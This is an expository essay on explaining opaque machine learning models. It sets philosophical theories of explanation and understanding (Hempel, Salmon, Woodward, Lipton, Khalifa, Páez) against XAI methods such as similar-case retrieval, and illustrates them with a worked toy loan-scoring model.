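# Explaining the decisions of opaque machine learning models with examples, analogies and changed inputs

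## Opaque models and the traditional idea of explanation

In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a programmer sets the rule that a computer program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers supply a large set of past cases, such as old loan applications marked with whether the borrower repaid. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function's outputs fit those cases well. The resulting trained model takes a new case and returns a prediction or a decision about it.

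Many trained models are opaque, meaning that no person can follow their computation well enough to see why they gave a particular output. This matters to a doctor reading a computed diagnosis or someone whose loan application has failed, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) developed in response. Much of what the field offers as explanation is a similar past case, an analogy, or a report of how the output changes when the input changes, none of which states a law or describes a mechanism. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation is, and on most of their accounts it is far from clear that any of these qualifies.

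### What makes a model opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "opaque" to philosophy in 2004, when writing about computer simulations. In Humphreys' sense, a simulation is opaque when it has too many steps between its starting and final states for a person to inspect most of them directly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes how later writers applied the idea to machine learning, particularly deep neural networks.

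A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a further function before sending the result on. Each step is simple enough to do by hand, but the network is hard to understand because there are so many steps and because the further function is usually nonlinear. As the philosopher Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI*, the effect of changing one input to a nonlinear system depends on the values of all the others, so it can't be considered by itself as it could in a linear system. Even a complete printout of the weights is therefore hard to relate to the features of a particular case.

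A model can also be opaque for reasons other than its size. Burrell (2016) listed corporate or state secrecy and lack of technical training alongside scale and complexity. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Its owner keeps the workings secret, but the documentation suggests that they are not too complex to follow, so disclosure would help a good deal. It would not help the builders of a network who already have access to every number in it. Facchini and Termine hold that what people mean by calling a system opaque also varies with their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities.

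Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of the reasons for a model's predictions, which is the problem the doctor and the loan applicant have. Learning opacity is a failure to understand how the weights develop during training. Even designers, who have full access to the training process, find parts of it baffling.

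An opaque model can be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust an opaque method for making images of black holes where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and that there is then little need to make the method explainable. Scientists have long trusted instruments on similar grounds. But a good track record only helps people decide whether to believe an output, and doesn't explain, for example, why a bank refused an application.

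### One prediction and the whole model

A made-up loan model, small enough to check by hand, gives these ideas something to work on. Money is in thousands.

The score is income − 2 × debt + 3 × years employed, but the employment term counts only if debt is below 10. Approval requires a score of at least 20.

An applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in employment. Subtracting twice the debt from the income leaves 6. The employment term is not counted, because the debt is not below 10. The score is therefore 6, and the bank refuses the loan.

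The user, whether applicant or loan officer, sees the figures and the decision but not the formula. The formula is opaque only because it is hidden, since anyone could follow the arithmetic. Hiding it puts the user in the position of a person facing a large network, while anyone who has the formula can check what an explanation method reports about it. How much a year of employment counts depends on the debt, and in this respect the toy model is quite like a real network.

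A person might want to understand this refusal, or they might want to understand the model, meaning the whole function from any applicant's figures to a decision. Páez describes these as different explananda, or things to be explained. A single output is a particular fact, like the result of an experiment, while a trained model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs and is in that way more like a law of nature. Writers on XAI often speak of transparency when they have the whole model in mind. A demanding version of transparency requires that a person could repeat the entire computation and understand each part of it.

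Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that understanding a decision can be fully separated from understanding the system that made it. Understanding why something happened involves being able to say what would have happened had things been different, and that takes some grasp of the system behind the event. Suppose the applicant hears only that the debt was too high. This is true, but the applicant still cannot tell whether a debt of 9 would have been low enough. It would not have been, because the score would be 30 − 18 + 6 = 18.

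### Post hoc methods

A post hoc method is a procedure that somebody applies to a trained model to help a person understand its outputs, leaving the model itself unchanged. Some aim at the whole model, for instance by fitting a short decision tree that imitates it. For single decisions, Páez names three kinds of device that researchers often use:

- Examples. The user sees one or more cases that throw light on the prediction. Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a system should report, with each new decision, the training cases it treats as most similar. They had doctors in mind, who already appeal to case studies to justify a treatment.
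- Analogies. Darwin argued for natural selection by comparing it with the way breeders select domestic animals. An analogy for a prediction likewise leans on something that the user already understands.
- Changed inputs, or causal manipulation. Somebody alters an input and observes the effect on the output. LIME, a technique that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, perturbs a single input and records how the predictions shift, with no regard to the computation in between.

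For the loan applicant, an example might be an earlier applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 12, whom the bank also refused. A changed input might be an income of 35 instead of 30, which still leads to refusal. The user can understand both facts without knowing the formula.

The XAI literature commonly calls all of this explanation. Páez objects that the word loses its definite meaning if it covers anything that helps people understand a decision better. The objection has force only if the word had a definite meaning to begin with, so we next describe what philosophers took that meaning to be.

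### Explanation by laws

Theories of scientific explanation deal with why things happen. They leave aside other everyday kinds of explanation, such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that these theories also share the assumption that a statement can be true and well supported without explaining anything. A bird guide, for example, correctly describes what a species looks like without explaining why it looks that way or behaves as it does.

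*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) shaped the modern debate and begins with the example of a thermometer. When a mercury thermometer is put quickly into hot water, the column drops for a moment before it climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the mercury warms and expands far more than the glass does. The explanation combines statements about particular circumstances, such as that the tube is glass and stands in hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, these logically imply that the column will fall and then rise.

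In Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the explanandum is the sentence that describes the event to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. They required that the explanandum follow deductively from the explanans. The explanans also had to be true, be testable by experiment or observation, and contain general laws that the deduction needs. Such an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, and someone with the same information beforehand could have predicted it.

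The loan refusal fits this form fairly well. The formula and the threshold of 20 serve as the laws, the applicant's three figures are the circumstances, and the refusal follows from them. It is disputed, though, whether anything inside a trained model deserves to be called a law. Hempel did not count every true generalization as one. That all gases expand when heated under constant pressure is a law, and it helps to explain why a particular gas expanded. But even if all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, that generalization is not a law and does not explain why any member is bald.

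Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 paper discusses a claim that bears on methods that work by showing similar cases. The nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons had held that pointing out a resemblance is sometimes explanation enough, as when astronomers explain shooting stars by identifying them as portions of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this explains the light in the sky only to someone who assumes the laws by which friction produces heat and light. They held that a similarity has explanatory value only when it comes with a reference to laws, at least a tacit one. By that standard, showing the user the earlier applicant with an income of 31 explains nothing unless the user can supply the rule that covers both refusals.

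Some events do not follow from any law with certainty. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished inductive explanation from deductive explanation. In his example, John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. If recovery is highly probable for patients who take penicillin, then this statistical law and the fact that Jones took the drug explain his recovery, although they do not entail it. They do not explain it if the probability is below one half.

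The best-known objections to Hempel are cases that meet all of his requirements and still seem to explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from its shadow, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones does not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

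The same problem arises with the loan model. It refuses every applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and under five years of employment. This generalization is true and entails the applicant's refusal, but years of employment make no difference at a debt of 12.

### Causes, unification and what-if questions

Salmon's first remedy was to look for factors that change probabilities. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Birth control pills don't change the probability of pregnancy among men, so they don't help explain why a man isn't pregnant. But different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. For example, the probabilities can be the same whether Y causes both X and Z, or X causes Y and Y causes Z.

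Salmon later explained events in terms of physical processes. In this account, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. For example, a scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless somebody keeps renewing it. Two causal processes interact when they meet and both remain changed afterwards. To explain an event is to trace the processes and interactions that led to it. The standard example is a collision of billiard balls, which is explained by following each ball's path to the point of impact.

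Tracing causal processes gets the direction of explanation right, but it doesn't separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. A billiard ball carries a smear of chalk as well as momentum, and only the momentum explains where the balls go next. Tracing can also give too much detail. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, too many for anyone to follow. Even a complete record of their paths would omit the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same final pressure. A full log of the arithmetic inside a neural network would probably fall short in the same way.

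Philip Kitcher argues that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton did this when he covered both falling bodies and the planets with one theory. Kitcher uses this idea to show why the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. We already derive the dimensions of things, from mountains to organisms, from how they originated and what has happened to them since. Deriving heights from shadows would add another pattern of argument but no new conclusions. Critics reply that Newton's mechanics works equally well in both directions of time. We can derive the present positions of the planets from their future ones, using the same laws and the same kinds of premises, but hardly anyone would say that the future positions explain the present ones.

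In James Woodward's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental change to C that affects E only through C. An explanation must contain a true causal generalization and a statement of the actual conditions, from which the outcome follows. It must also answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions.

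The electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has strength E = λ / (2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire, and the same reasoning gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. Changing the charge or the shape changes the field, but painting the wire does not, so its color is not part of the explanation. Likewise, the pills don't explain why Jones did not become pregnant, since Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

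Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock add that a causal generalization may hold over a wide or narrow range of interventions. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. Similarly, in the loan model, an extra year of employment raises the score by 3 when debt is below 10, but has no effect when debt is 10 or more. A user who discovers the rule among applicants with small debts and applies it to the refused applicant will wrongly expect an extra year of employment to raise that applicant's score.

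Woodward's account needs neither laws of nature nor physical contact, so it is the easiest of the five to apply to software. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applies it to AI models and notes that people who ask why a model classifies images as it does may be asking about different interventions. They may want to know which features of the image mattered, which involves changing the input, or how the mix of labels in the data affects the model, which involves changing the dataset.

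### Why the explanans must be true

Factivity is the requirement that the statements making up an explanation be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected this because a well-supported account would then be a correct explanation until contrary evidence appeared, and would stop being one afterwards. People instead say that such an account seemed correct at the time but never was. Páez reports a related argument that anyone who drops factivity has to accept that Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning gave genuine explanations.

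A false explanation can also have practical consequences. Suppose a loan officer says that the bank refused the applicant because two years of employment is too short. This is false, because the employment term never entered the score, but it sounds sensible and many applicants would accept it. An applicant who did, and came back after ten years in the same job with the same income and debt, would score 6 again.

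Some philosophers reject factivity, and their best evidence comes from science. The ideal gas law rests on the assumption that a gas consists of point particles that exert no forces on one another. No real gas is like that, yet scientists still explain the pressure of gases this way, even where more accurate treatments are available. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that such assumptions help because they are false, since they remove details that would hide the pattern the explanation is meant to show. Defenders of factivity reply that the false assumption is not part of what explains the pressure. Michael Strevens, for example, thinks that it shows which factors make no difference. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Potochnik agrees that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. It is hard to see how the loan officer's remark could meet any such standard,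 because it is wrong about the factor it singles out.

An explanation in the traditional sense must be true, but someone who cannot follow an opaque model's computation will struggle to check whether a stated reason for its decision is true. Páez concludes that most decisions of such models cannot be explained in this sense, and proposes that researchers look instead for ways of understanding a decision that do not require explaining it.

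## Whether understanding requires an explanation

Páez's proposal makes sense only if a person can understand something without having an explanation of it, and many philosophers deny this. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) argues that understanding why something occurs means grasping a correct explanation of it, so scientific understanding always requires explanation. Henk de Regt, whom Höhl describes in *Scientific Understanding* as something like a founding father of the debate, also equates understanding a phenomenon with having an adequate explanation of it. The best-known argument on the other side is Peter Lipton's essay "Understanding Without Explanation", published posthumously in 2009.

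### Lipton's argument

Lipton discusses only understanding why something is the case. People can understand Greek, or understand how to sew, without explaining anything, but nobody in this debate would be troubled by that. Kareem Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, reconstructs the argument and then replies to it. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Understanding why something happened consists in the knowledge that a correct explanation would supply. It is not the explanation itself.
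2. This knowledge is of four kinds: knowledge of causes, of necessity (that the thing had to happen), of possibility (that it could happen, or could have happened otherwise) and of unification (how it fits together with other things).
3. A person can get such knowledge from something other than an explanation.
4. So a person can understand why something happened without having an explanation of it.

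In Khalifa's comparison, burning wood gives heat, but other things do too. The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which Strevens would reject. Lipton offers that premise as the more natural way to speak, and supports the third premise with a series of examples. Several of these examples also assume that an explanation has to be explicit. Lipton thinks that explanations cannot be tacit but understanding can, meaning that a person can have it and use it without being able to put it into words.

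### The orrery and the expert operator

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it reverses direction for some weeks. This retrograde motion appears because Earth moves faster on an inner orbit and overtakes Mars, much as a slower car seems to slide backward to the passengers of a car that passes it. Lipton describes people who grasp this only when they see it happen in a planetarium or an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. They may be unable to state what they have learned, but Lipton holds that they now know what causes the backward motion and really do understand it.

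Victor Gijsbers, whom Höhl quotes, objects that watching can't be enough, since anyone can watch the planets turn back in the night sky. The visitor has to notice which features of the system matter, above all that Earth completes its orbit in less time. Gijsbers thinks anyone who has noticed this has an explanation, and that it would be pedantic to deny it because the person lacks the vocabulary. Höhl adds that a viewer has to interpret the model, for example by recognizing the balls as planets rather than electrons around a nucleus. She also accepts that a picture or a physical model can be an explanation, because her definition requires only a representation that gives reasons for some feature of a phenomenon.

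The dispute is partly about what "explanation" means. If an explanation is a set of statements, as Hempel and Oppenheim held, the tongue-tied visitor doesn't have one. If a mental picture counts as an explanation, the visitor has one, but then the claim that understanding requires explanation rules out very little. Neither side thinks that looking at the orrery is enough by itself for understanding.

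Lipton considers manipulation an even clearer source of tacit causal knowledge. A scientist who is expert at using a complicated machine may know a lot about what causes what inside it without being able to put that knowledge into words. Höhl responds with an example in which Amy and Bob use the same laser system, set its mirrors to the same positions and get the same clear signal. Amy can explain that these positions put the light beams in phase, so that they strengthen one another. Bob can say only that the many other positions he tried gave a worse signal. Höhl concludes that Amy has the more sophisticated understanding.

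That is surely right, but it doesn't follow that Bob has none. Gijsbers mentions people who learn a computer tutorial by heart and type in commands that mean nothing to them. Bob is better off, because he knows what would happen to the signal if somebody moved the mirrors. Höhl also worries that nobody, including the expert, could check an understanding that the expert cannot express. This seems too strong, because one could adjust the machine and see whether the expert had correctly predicted the result.

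### Falling weights, a rigged fight and Darwin's breeders

Lipton's example of understanding why something is necessary is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, as Aristotle's physics implies, a 5 kg weight tied to a 10 kg weight should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the 10 kg weight alone. But the pair weighs 15 kg, so it should also fall faster than the 10 kg weight alone. It can't do both, so acceleration can't depend on mass. Lipton holds that someone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass, even though the argument gives no cause and only shows that the opposite assumption leads to a contradiction. Höhl replies that a logical impossibility is a perfectly good reason, and that philosophers now accept many explanations that cite no causes.

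Lipton uses merely potential explanations, which would explain an event if they were true, to show that people can learn from false accounts. In one example, Baker is a far better boxer than Able but has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. Able floors Baker with a lucky punch in the fifth, so the agreement does not decide the fight. But someone who knows about the agreement and not the punch knows that Able was going to win anyway, and Lipton counts this as some understanding of why Able won.

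Lipton's essay also uses Darwin's comparison of natural selection with breeding. Breeders did not shape wild species, so their choices can't be the actual explanation of how those species became adapted. But their results show that selecting small differences over many generations can change a population a great deal, which makes it easier to see how selection could work in nature.

Lipton's discussion of unification draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Scientists learn their field partly through standard problems with known solutions, and they come to recognize new problems as similar, often without being able to say how they are similar. Lipton thinks these scientists know by analogy how the phenomena fit together.

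### Khalifa's reply

Khalifa accepts that the people in these examples understand something, but argues that explanation is the ideal of understanding. On this view, which he calls explanatory idealism, other ways of understanding should be judged by how closely they match the understanding a person gets from knowing a good and correct explanation.

One argument for it is that explanation comes with a guarantee. Given Lipton's first premise, anyone who knows a correct explanation thereby has some understanding. Deductions, analogies and the rest provide it only sometimes. Khalifa's example of a deduction that fails to provide it concerns parity, which is conserved when a process and its mirror image obey the same laws:

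- Either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist.
- There are no unicorns.
- So parity is conserved in strong interactions.

An argument can have true premises and a conclusion that follows from them without teaching any reader why parity is conserved. Khalifa gives the analogy that four is to number as D is to letter. The analogy is sound, but it doesn't help anyone understand why four is a number or why D is a letter. A doctor who makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis has a potential explanation but misunderstands the symptoms. Many people can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics that makes it possible.

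A refused loan applicant could easily be in this position. The bank might point to its earlier refusal of someone with an income of 31. The comparison would be accurate, but the applicant might still not know which of the shared features led to the refusals.

Khalifa also defends a bolder claim, which he calls the Superior Explanation Thesis. Whenever someone understands a thing without an explanation, there exists a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide all of that understanding and more. "Reasonably good" is meant to exclude explanations that make superhuman demands. He argues for the thesis by going through Lipton's examples:

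- The boxers. A correct explanation of Able's win includes the punch. Khalifa follows Woodward in holding that explanations must also answer what-if questions, so a good enough one will cover what would have happened in the tenth round.
- Galileo. Khalifa redescribes what Galileo had as critical information, meaning true beliefs that certain potential explanations are wrong. Someone who knows the real cause of acceleration must be able to rule out rivals such as mass, or else the person has merely guessed well. So this person knows what Galileo knew, and knows the cause too.
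- Kuhn's scientists. Either their sense of similarity already contains a general pattern of reasoning that covers both problems, or it doesn't. If it does, they have a tacit explanation. If it doesn't, a person who knows the pattern understands more than they do.
- The orrery and the machine. Suppose that explaining requires words. Then a person who can explain the machine knows everything that the silent expert knows, and also knows which words refer to which causes. Suppose instead that it doesn't require words. Then the expert can explain after all, for instance by flipping a switch in front of an audience to show that it starts and stops an oscillator. Khalifa sees no deep difference between this and explaining the same thing in sign language.

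### What survives on each side

The reply about the boxers is convincing, since someone who knows about both the agreement and the punch understands the result better than someone who knows about only one. The point about words is weaker. Khalifa points out that teachers seldom believe students who protest that their essays don't reflect how well they understand the subject. That is a reason to doubt that these students understand, but it doesn't show that someone who has grasped why Mars turns back would grasp it better after learning the word "orbit".

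Galileo's argument causes the most trouble for the thesis. Newton's physics directly explains the same fact. Near the ground, gravity pulls on a body of mass m with a force of mg, and acceleration is force divided by mass, so a = mg/m = g and the mass cancels out. This explanation assumes that gravity pulls in proportion to mass, and doesn't show that it had to. Galileo's argument, if it works, shows that heavier bodies could not have fallen faster. So the Newtonian explanation leaves out something that Lipton thinks Galileo understood.

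Khalifa expects the objection that he has replaced knowledge of necessity with critical information. He answers that refuting Aristotle was the more fundamental achievement, and that several philosophers doubt whether Galileo's argument proves a strict impossibility. He could also combine Galileo's argument with Newton's and call the two one explanation. That would protect the thesis, but only because any insight could be added to an explanation in this way.

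Lipton's conclusion holds as he stated it. Khalifa himself writes that Lipton provides compelling evidence that explanation is not necessary for understanding. Höhl grants that tacit understanding exists and denies only that it is the kind scientists aim at. However, Khalifa's examples of the unicorns and the letters show that a person can have a flawless analogy or deduction and still not understand why, so somebody has to check each case. The Superior Explanation Thesis is probably true of most ordinary events, but it is little use to a person who can't get the superior explanation, and Páez doubts that anyone can get one for the decisions of an opaque model.

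### Understanding as an ability

Checking whether somebody understands requires some idea of what understanding involves. Páez reports De Regt's example of a student who correctly says that increased carbon dioxide in the atmosphere causes global warming. The student knows the cause but does not yet understand the warming. Understanding it requires a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect, and the skill to use it.

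De Regt holds that scientists have this skill if they can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Whether they can varies with their training and period. Seventeenth-century physicists generally found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact, but after Newton's success, action at a distance became the standard of intelligibility. De Regt does not side with Lipton, however, because he thinks scientists need the skill to construct explanations.

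In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding a phenomenon as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it, including inferences about how to bring about a different outcome. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, which depend on how many such inferences a person can draw and how precise they are.

The refused applicant had an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in employment. Someone who knows only that debt counts against applicants understands a little about the refusal. Someone who can also say that the bank would have approved an income of 44 with the same debt (44 − 24 = 20) understands more. It takes still more understanding to see that a debt of 8 would have been low enough for this applicant (30 − 16 + 6 = 20), but not for one with the same income and only one year in employment (30 − 16 + 3 = 17).

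Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish this ability from the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something. The feeling is unreliable. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how detailed and deep their understanding is. We can test the ability publicly by asking people what would happen in a new case and checking whether they are right.

Although this account does not separate explanation from understanding, it partly supports Lipton's view. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that a successful explanation works by giving people the ability to answer what-if questions. But in a passage that Páez quotes, Ylikoski also writes that this ability can have various bases as long as the performance is correct. If so, it should not matter in principle whether the applicant's correct answers come from a formula, a collection of past cases or trying out different figures. Finnur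 Dellsén draws a similar conclusion more explicitly in *Beyond explanation*. In his account, a person understands a phenomenon by grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it belongs to, and can do so without having an explanation of it.

### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Lipton's argument allows for understanding without an explanation, but it still requires that what is understood be true, because it equates understanding with knowledge and nobody can know what is false. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard supports this requirement with the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand why his house burned down.

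Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory is false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer therefore cannot understand why the bridge fell. Much the same is true of an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a simplified model of the economy. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened requires truth only in simple cases, where a person can give a full analysis of the causes.

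He draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that models in science need only be "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, is false in respects that don't matter, or fails only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on what people want to use it for. Others take a middle position, requiring the central claims to be true but tolerating falsehoods in peripheral ones.

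Suppose someone tells the refused applicant that the bank approves a loan whenever income minus twice the debt is at least 20. This is false as a general rule because it ignores employment, but it gives the right answer for everyone with a debt of 10 or more, since employment doesn't count for them. The rule is accurate enough for an applicant who can't get their debt below 10, but relying on it could harm one who can pay off 4 of the 12. For that applicant, the rule gives 30 − 16 = 14 and predicts another refusal, when the bank would approve the loan.

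The cases of the burnt house and the bridge don't conflict if understanding requires true answers to what-if questions. The owner of the house will get these answers wrong, for example by thinking that a night watchman would have saved it. Newton's physics is extremely accurate for objects like bridges, so the engineer will get them right. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take a similar position, allowing false assumptions in a model but insisting that the inferences people draw with it be correct.

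In his later chapter, Páez objects that many what-if statements can't be checked, since nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. De Regt therefore requires only that the inferences fit the evidence and be consistent with one another, not that they be true. The objection is somewhat persuasive for climates and economies, but much less so for a trained model, at least where a user can enter changed figures and see the result. Even someone with no idea how the loan model works could find out this way whether it would have approved an application with an income of 44.

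### Páez's three routes to understanding a decision

In 2019 Páez applied these ideas to explainable AI. He took from Lipton the idea that people can come to understand a system without an explanation, by tinkering with it or comparing it with something familiar. He took from Elgin the idea of exemplification, in which an item highlights some of its own properties and plays down the rest. For instance, a worked example in a logic textbook can show a student how a rule of deduction operates. The student's grasp of the rule depends on the example at first, but gradually becomes independent of it as the student applies the rule to new problems.

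Páez then pointed out that researchers were already using exemplification, analogy and causal manipulation to help people understand individual decisions. He classed all three as alternative routes to understanding, whatever the researchers call the results. On this view, a similar past case need not come with the law that Hempel and Oppenheim demanded, but it must leave the user understanding the decision.

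He is not confident that the routes lead to much understanding. He argues that people who only change inputs and watch outputs are generalizing from a few observations without knowing how the model works. A loan officer might raise the refused applicant's income from 30 to 35 and then to 40, see a refusal each time, and decide that income makes no difference to someone with a debt of 12, even though the model would have approved the loan at an income of 44.

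## Similar past cases as grounds for a prediction

An explanation by similar case shows the user one or more stored cases that resemble the current one, along with their outcomes. Writers on explainable AI usually credit a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues with the idea of attaching such cases to an opaque model's output.

Caruana and colleagues worked with a neural network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes how their method found past cases to show. The network had a hidden layer of units between its inputs and output. For each patient, this layer produced a list of numbers called activations, one per unit. The method measured the distance between the new patient's activations and those of every patient in the training data, and returned the closest patients.

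The 1999 paper reports no trials with doctors. A South Korean group published a similar idea the same year and tested it more thoroughly on data, but later writers mostly overlooked it. Keane and Kenny went through 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that pair a neural network with similar cases in this way. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

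### Neighbors that decide and neighbors added afterwards

Some models work entirely by comparing cases. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training cases, finds the k cases closest to a new one and returns the most common outcome among them. If k is 3 and two of the three closest earlier borrowers failed to repay, the classifier predicts that the new applicant will fail to repay. Those three cases are the actual grounds for the prediction, and a user who knows how the classifier measures distance can check the prediction by hand.

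A typical neural network makes predictions from its weights, without consulting its training cases. Those cases shaped the weights, but deleting them after training wouldn't change the predictions. Showing similar cases alongside a prediction therefore requires a second system to search for them. Keane and Kenny call the network and this second system together a twin-system.

In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) describes the neighbors in this arrangement as a kind of surrogate for the model. He reasons that most machine learning methods are more likely to give two similar cases the same output than different ones, though he accepts that there are always exceptions. How well the neighbors match what the model does (their fidelity) then depends on how the second system picks them.

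### Choosing a representation and a distance

To build such a system, a developer chooses how to represent a case, either by its raw features or by activations inside the network, and how to measure the distance between two representations. The program then retrieves the closest cases and displays them with their outcomes.

The default is usually Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two cases' features. Suppose the bank from the earlier example compares the refused applicant with three past applicants, Dina, Omar and Ruth.

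| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score | Decision | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 12 | 2 | 6 | refused | – |
| Dina | 30 | 9 | 3 | 21 | approved | 3.2 |
| Omar | 30 | 12 | 10 | 6 | refused | 8 |
| Ruth | 60 | 27 | 1 | 6 | refused | 33.6 |

Dina is the nearest neighbor, but the bank approved her loan. Omar is more than twice as far away, yet the model gives him the same score as the applicant because it ignores employment at a debt of 12. The ranking by distance also depends on the units. If the bank recorded money in hundreds instead of thousands, Dina's distance would be about 30 and Omar's would still be 8. Developers can put all features on a common scale, but that is also a choice about how much each feature should count, and the model may weigh them differently.

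One remedy is to weight each feature by its importance to the model. The Korean group set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the changes over the training set, which gives the same weights for everybody. In the loan model, employment would get a positive weight because it matters for applicants with small debts, so Omar would again look unlike the applicant.

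Nugent and Cunningham (2005) instead used weights that hold only around the case in question. Their method makes small changes to that case, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. For the loan model's score near the applicant, the method would give income a weight of 1, debt 2 and employment 0. Omar's distance would then be 0 and Dina's 6, correctly ranking Omar as closer to the applicant.

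Another way to take the model into account is to measure distance between its activations, as Caruana and colleagues did. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets minimal tests for similarity measures. The first compares a trained network with one whose weights are random. If a measure ranks the training cases in nearly the same order for both, it probably doesn't depend on the model. Distance between raw features has to fail because it doesn't involve the network. Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer passed, but Euclidean distance over all the hidden layers together failed.

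Their second test requires the closest training case to have the label that the model predicted. Otherwise the user is told, in effect, that an image shows a cat because a similar image shows a dog. On a scale where 1 is perfect, raw Euclidean distance scored 0.615 on average and last-layer distance 0.880. The best measure scored 0.996. It compares the directions in which two cases would push the network's weights if training continued on them. It scored only 0.753 on a third test, which doesn't allow a frog to be used as the reason for labeling a cat "animal".

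The developer must also decide what to display. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a tool that marks each retrieved case with its true class and lets the user choose how many cases to see. But the true outcome can differ from the model's prediction. A past borrower may have repaid a loan that the model would have refused, and a user who sees only the repayment learns little about the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses language models in place of human participants in a user study, supplies both the true label and the predicted label for each of two neighbors.

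### Similar for whom?

Using the model's own computations to measure similarity creates a different problem, because the matching cases may not look similar to the user. The last number the loan model computes before its decision is the score, and Ruth has the same score as the applicant, even though she has twice the income and more than twice the debt. The applicant would probably wonder what they have in common, and would need the formula to find out.

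Users can also accept a case as similar for the wrong reason. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two things that are both red and round. A person may assume the color matters when the model's output depends on the shape. Omar matches the applicant in both income and debt, so a user could make the same mistake about which one affected the model's output.

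Hüllermeier explains why simple distance measures tend to mislead. Features differ in importance, and the value of one can determine whether another matters, as debt does for employment in the loan model. A measure that accounts for this may be too complicated for users to follow, and he thinks users who can't see why two cases count as similar are unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

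He also objects that a degree of similarity is hard to interpret. Suppose a model puts an academic journal in quality category B, and the journal's manager is shown another B journal with similar citation figures. The manager may reasonably ask whether the difference between the two is big enough to justify an A. In the loan example, a reader can't tell from the number 3.2 that the 3 units of debt between Dina and the applicant cross a threshold, while the 8 years between Omar and the applicant make no difference.

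Showing several neighbors helps a little. Hüllermeier suggests that a user can trust a prediction more if most of the neighbors share its class, and less if they are mixed. This is sound for a model that decides by neighbors, but less sound for an opaque model, because the mixture depends on the chosen distance. The applicant's two nearest neighbors, Dina and Omar, had opposite outcomes, but the applicant's score of 6 is far below the 20 needed for approval.

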